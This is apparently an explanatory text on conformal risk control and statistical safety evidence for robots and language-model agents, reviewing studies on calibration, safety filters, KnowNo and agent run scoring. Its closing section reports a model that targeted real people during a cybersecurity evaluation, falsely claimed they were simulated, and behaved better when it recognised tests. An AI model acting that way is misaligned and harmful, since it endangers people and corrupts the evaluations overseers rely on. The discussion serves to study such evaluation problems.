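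Conformal risk control compares the same trips at different settings. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) that this requires knowing the loss from decisions the system did not take. A trip can be replayed with another λ in a simulator, but not on the street. Learn-then-test can use separate trips for each setting, although testing three settings in sequence on the street would then take 897 trips instead of 299.

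### When more caution causes a collision

Hazard losses often violate the condition that more caution never makes a trip worse. At λ = 0.4 metres, the robot might travel safely along a quiet, narrow pavement. At 0.8 metres, the pavement is too narrow for its margin, so it detours through a busy junction and hits someone there. The loss for this trip rises from 0 to 1. The same problem arises if the loss counts cyclists who ride into the robot when it stops, because a larger λ causes more stops.

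Conformal risk control can then fail badly. Suppose 100 settings each lead to a different route, every route has a 3% collision rate, and collisions on different routes are independent. Each route has a 4.9% chance of no collisions in 99 trips, so there is a 99% chance that at least one route has none. The rule would select that route, although its true collision rate is three times the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

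They also give a remedy, which is to replace each trip's loss with its upper envelope:

L̃(λ) = the largest loss at λ or any more cautious setting.

A trip with a collision at 0.8 metres then counts as a collision at every setting up to 0.8 metres. The envelope never rises with λ and is never below the true loss, so the original guarantee applies. But it may make the robot very cautious if losses often rise with λ. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that can improve any valid controller, including one that uses the envelope.

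Other methods keep the original losses and allow for the chance that the selected setting did well by luck. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee depends on stability, or how much the risk changes when the new example joins the calibration set. For any bounded loss and a fixed grid of settings, he bounds how far the expected loss can exceed α. With ten settings and 999 independent trips, the bound is 6.7 percentage points, too large to be useful for a 1% limit. Reducing it to half a point takes about 235,000 trips. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise needs a calibration set that is large relative to the grid. For rare hazards, learn-then-test is the better choice.

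*Conformal Policy Control* puts the control parameter on the policy instead of the loss. It starts from a policy known to be safe and caps how much more likely a new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. The engineers know both policies' action probabilities, so they can estimate the new policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's data. The method searches from safe to aggressive settings and stops before the estimated risk, corrected for finite data, exceeds the risk limit.

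This would spare the engineers from driving with untested settings, but the weights can become extreme over long trips. If each of 1,000 actions is 1% more likely under the new policy, the weight for the whole trip is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The safe policy must also take each of the new policy's actions at least occasionally.

### Damaged robots that choose their own route

*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) applied the envelope to simulated four-legged Go2 robots and humanoid H1 robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each mission offered a direct route over hazardous terrain, a mixed route and a long, easy detour. The robot could also decline the mission.

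The study compared several kinds of planner. One uses a decision policy, which scores the routes and declines unless its preferred route beats declining by a required margin. Raising that margin can only turn a choice into a refusal, so it never increases the loss. The planners with outcome models predict how each route would go and take the fastest one that meets the required margin. If the margin rises, such a planner may switch from a route the robot can manage to one it cannot, so the loss can increase, which is why the study needs the envelope.

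The calibration examples were 100 robots, and each robot's loss was the share of missions on which it chose an infeasible route. Iqbal and Kumar computed a separate envelope for each robot. For a 5% limit, the rule requires the average envelope to be at most 4.05%. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of the data, as percentages of all missions.

| Planner | Go2, infeasible route | Go2, declined | H1, infeasible route | H1, declined |
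|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision policy | 3.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Model of whole routes | 2.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 34.9% |
| Model of each terrain | 2.8% | 7.7% | 4.1% | 36.4% |

The outcome models led to far fewer refusals in the comparison, even though the envelope made their calibration stricter. On Go2, much of this advantage disappears against a decision policy that declined 8.2% of missions after being trained with a well-chosen penalty for infeasible routes. However, the best penalty changed with the risk limit, while the outcome models needed only a new margin when the limit changed.

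Under a stricter limit of 2%, the model of whole routes declined 71.5% of H1 missions, partly because it rejected every route in 6 of the 20 splits. The 5% limit did not hold in every split, which a marginal guarantee allows. The highest rates were 5.7% for the model of each terrain and 5.8% for the decision policy, both on H1.

Iqbal and Kumar warn that their loss concerns the choice of route, not the physical probability of falling or failing a mission. They tested each robot twice in each condition and counted a route as feasible only if every trial on every stretch succeeded. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of success on each of a route's six stretches. The route has a 28% chance of passing all 12 trials and being counted as feasible, even though the robot would complete it only 53% of the time. The study also combined recorded results from separate stretches instead of running the robots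 along complete routes.

They add that declined missions count as successes in the average. The model of each terrain chose an infeasible route on 4.1% of all H1 missions, but on about 6.4% of the missions it accepted. For the delivery robot, the engineers should score observed collisions and count only the trips it makes. Otherwise they could meet any limit by adding trips on which the robot stays parked.

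### Testing a safety filter on complete runs

A safety filter lets an ordinary controller run until danger is near, then hands over to a backup policy. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate a filter in two phases and test it on a simulated car that must overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. A neural network estimates how safe the car would remain under the backup policy.

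In the first phase, they use conformal prediction to subtract a margin from this estimate, and the backup takes over when the result is zero or less. They acknowledge that the new margin can cause closed-loop shift. In the second phase, they fix the complete system, run it from new starting states and count the runs with a violation, meaning a collision or a departure from the road.

The ordinary controller ignored the other vehicles and had violations in 46% of 50 runs. With each of five separately trained filters, the rates were 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. An ensemble that followed whichever filter predicted the safest outcome had a rate of 4%.

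More caution did not steadily reduce violations, and the filter with the largest margin had the most. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin activates the backup far from other vehicles, in situations that were rare in its training. They also note that 50 runs may be too few to show a trend, but the result is a good reason not to assume that caution always helps.

For the second phase, they state that after k violations in N runs, the probability of a safe run has the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). Their proof sets the miscoverage level from k, which they know only after the runs, so the usual conformal guarantee does not justify the stated distribution. But the 5% point of this distribution is the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, which is valid for independent runs. Two violations in 50 runs therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the ensemble's violation rate.

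In the same data, the best single filter had one violation in 50 runs, which would give an upper limit of 9.1% if it had been the only candidate. Because it was selected as the best of five, the Bonferroni correction raises the limit to 12.6%.

### Severity and tail risk

A light touch on one trip in 100 adds as much to the average loss as an impact ten times as severe on one trip in 1,000. Tail-risk measures give more weight to the severe impact. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 90% level is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases.

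For a yes-or-no hazard, CVaR adds nothing to a limit on the hazard's probability. If the robot hits someone on a share p of trips, and p is below 10%, the average loss over the worst tenth of trips is 10p. A 1% limit on CVaR is then the same as a 0.1% limit on the collision rate. CVaR is useful only if the engineers grade the harm, for example by impact speed.

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, extend conformal risk control to CVaR and related measures. They write the tail risk as a weighted average, in which losses in the worst tenth have weight 10 and all others have weight 0. The calibration rule becomes

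(sum of wᵢLᵢ + w_max × B) / (sum of wᵢ + w_max) ≤ θ,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i, w_max is the largest weight and θ is the risk limit. The new case might belong to the worst tenth, so the rule gives it weight 10. Its contribution to the left side is then about ten times as large as under ordinary conformal risk control, and the engineers need about ten times as much data for the same limit.

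Eom and Ersal tested this in 1,000 simulations of a vehicle avoiding a moving obstacle, with predictions that were off by half a metre in each direction. A standard planner, which sampled possible obstacle positions from the faulty predictor, broke the risk limit in 52.9% of runs and avoided the obstacle in 67.5%. With calibrated margins, the vehicle broke the limit in 6.0% of runs and avoided the obstacle in every run. The 6.0% is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over obstacle paths.

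The comparison favours the new method because only its calibration data revealed the prediction error. A standard planner that first corrected this error would be a fairer baseline. The theory also assumes that the distribution of losses is known, whereas the study estimated it from 100 examples. The calibrated loss is the prediction error, not the harm from a collision, so the engineers would still need to prove that the planner uses the margin correctly. The 1,000 runs without a collision are more direct evidence, and put the collision rate in that simulator below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

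### Adjusting caution in service

Conformal decision theory changes λ after every decision and needs no calibration set. If larger λ means more caution, the update in *Conformal Decision Theory* is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε),

where ℓₜ is the latest loss, ε is the target and η is the step size. This resembles adaptive conformal inference, but it adjusts the robot's behaviour instead of the size of a prediction set. Lekeufack and colleagues prove that over t decisions

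average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t.

Like the bound for adaptive conformal inference, this one holds for any sequence of events. But it assumes that there is a setting, λ_safe, that brings the average loss to the target or below within K steps, whatever happens. This assumption may fail for a robot, which may have no action that is safe in every situation, whereas a prediction set can always grow to include every answer. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) keeps the assumption when it applies the method to robots that must avoid each other.

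Suppose the delivery robot starts at λ_safe, K is 1, and each trip counts as one decision. The bound still allows one collision in the first 1,000 trips, which is 100 times the rate in the hazard claim. If the loss records only collisions, the robot also won't become more cautious until it has hit someone.

In their navigation test, Lekeufack and colleagues instead used the distance to the nearest person as the loss and targeted an average of at least two metres. Their robot crossed a recorded crowd in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three highest step sizes. A planner with adaptive prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions, partly because the recorded people walked into the robot when it stopped. These results come from one video with one start and one goal.

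At the lowest step size, the robot hit someone although its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also had a collision. Both met the two-metre target, so meeting it is weak evidence of safety. The method is better suited to frequent, tolerable failures, such as the dropped items in the study's simulated factory, where it kept the failure rate at the 5% target.

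### Direct calibration or composition

Direct calibration usually gives a tighter limit than composition because it does not count coinciding misses twice or include misses that do no harm. It also needs no assumption about how the modules' errors depend on each other. After 1,000 encounters without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the robot's collision rate is 0.30% per encounter. Combining separate limits in the fault tree gave 0.82% without assuming independence, from 1,000 tests each of the backup and the brakes. Only the calculation for the whole tree matched 0.30%.

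The main drawback of direct calibration is the number of trips it requires. Supporting the robot's hazard claim takes about 300,000 trips without a collision, or 8,300 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 robots could do that in under two weeks at eight hours a day. But if the true collision rate were exactly at the limit, the test would injure three people on average. A human minder could walk beside each robot and stop it in time, but the engineers would have to count every rescue as a collision. A simulator avoids the danger, but the guarantee then applies only to simulated streets. With composition, the engineers can test the brakes 82,000 times on a rig without putting anyone at risk.

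Direct evidence also applies to only one version of the system. Chang and Ahmed certified the clearance of trajectories from recorded drives, but they make no such claim for the closed loop. They say that claim would require calibrating the complete driving policy with every part fixed. If the delivery robot's engineers retrain the detector, they need another 300,000 trips, whereas with a fault tree they can still use the existing brake test results.

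*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) tries to reuse evidence from one version for another by treating each control policy as a calibration example. It limits the rate of "false-go" decisions, which approve a policy whose risk is too high. Concentrating simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe operation reduced this rate from 8.6% to 4.4%, with 152 runs instead of 400. The guarantee assumes that a new policy is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and selecting policies for their performance violates this assumption. Engineers normally release a new version because it performed best, so the assumption would rarely hold for the robot.

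Evidence from one place may not apply in another either. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated a planner's clearance predictions separately for each city, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore, although the Singapore figure is due to a few large errors.

A collision count also does not show what to repair. If the robot hits someone on trip 40,000, the engineers need the detector's and predictor's records to find out why. They can also use component data before the test to choose one value of λ, then test only that value on new trips. Testing a single value requires no correction for multiple testing. A mistake in the component analysis could lead the engineers to choose a value that fails the test, but it would not invalidate the result.

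## Making the argument for language-model planners and agents

Suppose the delivery company adds a large language model that turns a customer's message into the robot's next action. A customer writes "leave the parcel by the door", but the house has a front door and a side door. The detector, the trajectory predictor and the braking planner can all work correctly while the robot carries the parcel to the wrong door. To calibrate against such mistakes, the engineers need to know what the customer meant, and a laser scanner can't measure that.

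### Asking for help when the set has several members

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called KnowNo, in which a robot acts alone if the language model's prediction set has one member and asks a person otherwise. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

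A language model can phrase the same action in many ways, and the probability it assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length. KnowNo therefore turns the decision into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four candidate actions, A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidences.

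For each calibration example, a person marks the correct letter, and the nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's confidence in that letter. If the usual rule gives a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set contains every option with confidence of at least 0.2. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal one and 0.05 to each other option, the set contains both bowls, so the robot asks for help. The person picks the correct action if the set contains it and otherwise stops the robot. If the correct option is E, the person supplies the missing action.

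The proof considers three cases:

1. The set contains only the correct action, and the robot takes it.
2. The set contains the correct action and others, and the person picks the correct one.
3. The set omits the correct action, and the task counts as a failure.

Conformal prediction limits the probability of the third case to α, so the robot chooses correctly in at least 1 − α of tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and used the Beta distribution to choose a stricter level, so that the limit would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% confidence.

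### Calibrating a whole sequence of actions

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the model reads next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore gives each calibration task a single score, which is the maximum over its steps of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. PASC uses the same kind of maximum for text processing, but KnowNo computes it from the correct answers. The robot can apply the resulting threshold one step at a time, because the maximum is within the threshold exactly when the value at every step is.

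This design also deals with closed-loop shift. Each step in the calibration sequences follows only correct actions. During deployment, the robot stays on such a path as long as each prediction set covers the correct action. It reaches unfamiliar situations only after a set misses the correct action, when the task already counts as failed under the bound.

Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either a Coke or a Sprite. The engineers then calibrate on the acceptable action to which the model assigns the highest confidence at each step. The guarantee holds only if the person who helps also picks the acceptable option that the model ranks highest.

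Ren and colleagues ran their main experiments on PaLM-2L, a Google model of the time.

| Robot test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

Without help, the robots planned correctly in only 41% and 62% of tasks. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total, they produced as many correct plans as with KnowNo but asked for help in 100% and 81% of tasks. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of content. On the kitchen tasks, 87% of its plans were still correct, but it needed help in 86% of the tasks. Today's models would probably need much less help, but the argument does not depend on the model.

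### Why this is not a bound on harm

KnowNo limits how often the robot chooses an action that the user did not intend. The limit assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, that the person always helps correctly, and that the robot carries out each action without error. In the kitchen test, plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because of execution errors. If the person had picked the wrong option in 5% of requests, the share of correct plans could have fallen by 3 percentage points.

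An unintended action may also be harmless, such as fetching the wrong drink, and an intended one may be dangerous, such as waiting in a cycle lane at the customer's request. The 15% of tasks in which the robot may choose wrongly could include every task with a metal bowl and a microwave. To support a hazard claim, the engineers would have to label the harmful actions and calibrate on tasks in which one is available, much as they calibrate the detector on encounters.

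### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams of robots. If three robots each have 20 possible actions, a planner that treats them as a single robot must compare 20³ = 8,000 combinations. The new method chooses an action for one robot at a time, taking the earlier choices into account, so the language model scores only 60 options per round, 20 for each robot.

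A mission with three robots and five rounds is then a sequence of 15 decisions. The score is again 1 minus the lowest confidence in a correct decision, and every robot uses the same threshold. Each robot has its own prediction set, so the user can see which one needs help. By the theorem, the team plans correctly in at least 1 − α of missions, provided that help is correct, execution is flawless, and objects stay in known places.

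When a robot's set has several members, the team can choose again in a different order before it asks a person, which weakens the guarantee. Wang and colleagues argue that this is valid because the calibration sequences also use varying orders. But the team keeps an order because it produced single-member sets, and that selection can favour errors. Suppose that in 10% of missions, one of two orders gives a set with only a wrong action, and the other gives a set with several members. With a random order, the sets miss the right action in 5% of missions. A team that switches order whenever a set has several members ends up with the wrong action in all 10%. Asking the person immediately avoids this problem.

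### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

A language-model agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. The delivery company might use one to answer customers, look up addresses and door codes, and send out robots. One hazard is that the agent gives a customer's door code to a stranger.

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give the wrong reliability for the whole run, even if every confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues, shows this with a coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps that each succeed half the time, and it correctly reports 50% confidence for both. The product is 25%. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one step needs heads and the other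 needs tails, the run never succeeds.

The result also depends on how engineers define a successful step. In the heads-and-tails case, the first step can achieve its own goal while making the second one impossible. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. The first step then never succeeds, so 50% is no longer a calibrated confidence. They conclude that this definition removes the problem, although nobody can observe such success while the agent is running. That conclusion is too strong, because when both steps need heads, each still succeeds half the time under the new definition, and the product is still 25% instead of 50%.

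The correct calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(run succeeds) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T),

where λₜ is the probability that step t fails if all earlier steps succeeded. With λ = 1% at every step, a run of 50 steps succeeds 60.5% of the time. The later terms are harder to estimate, because only runs without an earlier failure provide data for them.

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly steps depend on each other in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates of the steps therefore underestimated the success rate of the whole run. In chains of questions, they found this dependence in only one of four conditions, and the evidence for it was weak. As with the two-stage security agent, the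 dependence varies with the task, so engineers have to measure it for their own agent.

Positive dependence makes the product of true success rates pessimistic, but the product of an agent's stated confidences may still be unsafe to use because those confidences can be too high. In the survey's experiments, the stated confidences did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only at late steps.

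### Agents that retry and agents that roll back

The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but many agents retry a failed tool call or make a new plan. If a call works 90% of the time and the agent can retry it once, the step succeeds 99% of the time, provided the attempts are independent. Lin and colleagues state that their results on multiplying step probabilities do not apply to such agents.

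The formula still works for irreversible harm. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of sending a door code to the wrong person, two attempts have a chance of about 0.2%, and no later step can take the code back. The engineers should therefore count every attempt as a step when they estimate harm, even though retries make the task more likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues similarly contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong recipient. Two runs can be equally likely to fail even if only one needs a person to step in.

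An agent has to locate a mistake before it can undo it. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to find an unbroken stretch of a failed run that contains the decisive error, the earliest one from which the agents could not recover. A language model rates how likely each step is to be that error, and the method removes steps from one end until the sum of the remaining ratings falls to a calibrated threshold.

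The only real data with human labels were 184 failed runs. At 80% coverage, removing steps from the end discarded 31% of a run on average. But the remaining stretch always starts at the first step, so rolling back to its start means restarting the whole task. Removing steps from the beginning discarded only 12%, so an agent that rolled back would still have to redo 88% of its work.

Feng and colleagues tested rollbacks on synthetic failures in mathematics problems. Agents solved 68% to 77% of the problems, depending on the dataset, after a rollback based on the conformal set, and 67% to 76% after a rollback to the single most suspicious step. The differences were within the margin of error. The method assumes that each failed run has one decisive error. Its guarantee covers only runs that have already failed, so the method helps with repairs but does not limit how often agents fail.

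### Accepting or stopping a whole run

For a limit on failures, engineers can treat each complete run as one example, as they do with the robot's trips. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give every step a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, based for instance on whether a retrieved document supports the answer. They combine these into

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T).

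Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a run score of 0.316. The system accepts the run if this score is at most λ, and otherwise stops, searches again or asks a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed, and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control then selects the largest λ that keeps the expected loss within α.

As with the maximum score per trip, only the complete runs have to be exchangeable. The product in the run score doesn't require independent steps, because the method uses the score only to rank runs.

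Opoku and Banahene argue that calibrating on the final answer alone misses earlier failures, such as an answer that sounds right but has no support in the retrieved document. This is true if the calibration loss counts only wrong final answers. If the loss counted failures at every step, a threshold on the final-answer score would meet the same limit for exchangeable runs, because the guarantee depends on what the loss counts. The system might have to stop more runs, though, because the score determines how many it can accept.

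Tests of the method used scripted agents that searched public text and used deterministic tools, without calling a language-model service. In the most realistic test, the tasks became harder after calibration, and the target was 8%.

| Rule | Accepted and failed, of all runs | Stopped runs | Failed, of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% | 81% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% | – | – |
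| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The full method met its target mainly by stopping most runs, and 40% of the answers it accepted still came from failed runs. That 40% matters to a user who sees only accepted answers.

The fixed threshold missed the target by a wide margin because the new tasks were not exchangeable with the old ones. The full method gives more weight to similar past runs and subtracts a margin from the target:

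margin = √(ln(m/δ) / (2 × effective number of runs)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the allowed chance of error. The effective number of runs was about 321. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence, the margin is 9.1 percentage points, more than the whole 8% target. The theorem also adds a term for how far the tasks have drifted, which engineers can only estimate. The 5.5% is therefore an experimental result and not a consequence of the theorem. Opoku and Banahene themselves describe the drift bound as a warning tool and recommend fresh calibration data when it grows.

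### Building controllers from written requirements

A language model can also translate a requirement into temporal logic once, before the robot moves. Software then builds a controller that provably satisfies the formula. But the translation can be wrong, in which case the controller may violate what the user meant. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) limits the risk of issuing such a controller.

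They ask the model for ten translations of each requirement, group those that mean the same, and rank the groups by size. The controller must satisfy the k most common meanings at once. Suppose a customer writes "go to the office, then the shop, and avoid the car park". One translation bans the car park for the whole trip, and another bans it only until the robot reaches the shop. A controller that satisfies both never enters the car park, so it is correct under either reading. If no controller can satisfy the combined formula, the system declines.

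The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller and the combined formula does not imply the intended one. A larger k adds constraints, so it never increases this loss, and conformal risk control can choose k. The guarantee is

P(the system issues a controller and it violates the intended requirement) ≤ α.

It assumes that new requirements are exchangeable with those used for calibration and that the controller software is correct. Bayat and Jungers calibrated on 300 specifications for a simulated vehicle and tested on another 826, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

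| Method | Issued and wrong | Issued |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, no guarantee | 22.7% | 88.5% |
| α = 25% | 22.9% | 89.5% |
| α = 20% | 16.4% | 86.3% |
| α = 15% | 13.5% | 84.6% |
| α = 10% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 15%, about 16% of the issued controllers were wrong by this measure, which is somewhat pessimistic because a controller can satisfy the intended requirement even if its formula doesn't imply it. At α = 10%, the system declined every request. Combining all ten translations helps only if their errors differ, and the combined formula implied the intended one in only 82% of cases. Repeated answers from one model share errors, as do programs written independently from the same specification.

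Bayat and Jungers add the rule "never enter an obstacle" to every formula themselves instead of having the language model generate it. This is more useful for a hazard claim than the study's calibration, because a mistranslation can send the vehicle to the wrong region but can't remove the rule against collisions. The delivery company can do the same by keeping the braking planner outside the language model's control. Misunderstood instructions then mostly cause misplaced parcels, and the collision claim still depends on the detector, predictor and brakes.

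### Labels, open-ended actions and changing tools

Every method above needs someone to decide what the correct action was. An angry customer's message may have many good replies, and people may not agree on which is best. Opoku and Banahene warn that if the risk score is poor, their method will reliably control the wrong quantity. A hazard claim can partly avoid this difficulty, because people need to agree only on whether a listed harm occurred. For example, they can check a log to see whether the agent sent a door code to a number that was not on the order.

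Actions are also harder to list. Wang and colleagues' robots choose from a fixed list, and KnowNo includes option E for actions not listed and can ask a person for help. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no such list, and engineers can't calibrate on harmful actions that nobody has thought of. They can instead restrict what the agent's tools do. If the database releases a door code only to the phone number on the order, leaking the code to another number requires a fault in the database software, which engineers can test by ordinary means. This is a containment argument like the one for braking, with permissions in place of distances.

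Tools, documents and models change as well. A new version of the booking system can return results in a different format, and the supplier may replace the language model. Any such change can break the exchangeability of new runs with the calibration runs, just as retraining the detector does for the robot.

Rare harms require as many examples here as on the street, so supporting a limit of one leak in 100,000 tasks again takes about 300,000 runs without a leak. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step tasks, and labeling 300,000 at that rate would take 3,000 hours. Generating the runs may be easier than labeling them, because a company can run thousands of agents at once in a simulated office, where a leak hurts nobody.

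### Agents that recognise tests

Simulated runs are useful for calibration only if the agent behaves in them as it does in service. A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, may notice signs of a test and act on them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 after it had targeted real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model often stated in its reasoning that the people were simulated, and gave invalid justifications.

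The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. The explanation matters for calibration because an improvement that depends on recognising the test may disappear once the model is deployed.

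Suppose the delivery company's agent leaks a door code in one of 1,000 tasks when it treats the task as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the simulated tasks, the engineers measure one leak in 10,000 tasks. The true rate in service is ten times as high, and running more simulated tasks only makes the engineers more confident in the wrong figure. The bias can also go the other way if a model behaves worse because it believes no real person can be hurt.

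More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that the models they examined could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But models are getting better at recognizing evaluations, and AISI cites this as one reason to interpret its own misalignment results cautiously.

The safest source of calibration data is supervised service. The agent handles real orders, a person approves every message that contains a door code, and the engineers count each message the person blocks as a leak. Leaks are too rare for a quick comparison with the simulated runs, but the engineers can compare more common behaviour, such as how often the agent asks for help or looks up a code it does not need. A clear difference would show that the simulated runs are not exchangeable with real ones. Finding no difference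 would be weaker evidence, because an agent could behave identically on routine orders and differently on the few where a leak is possible.
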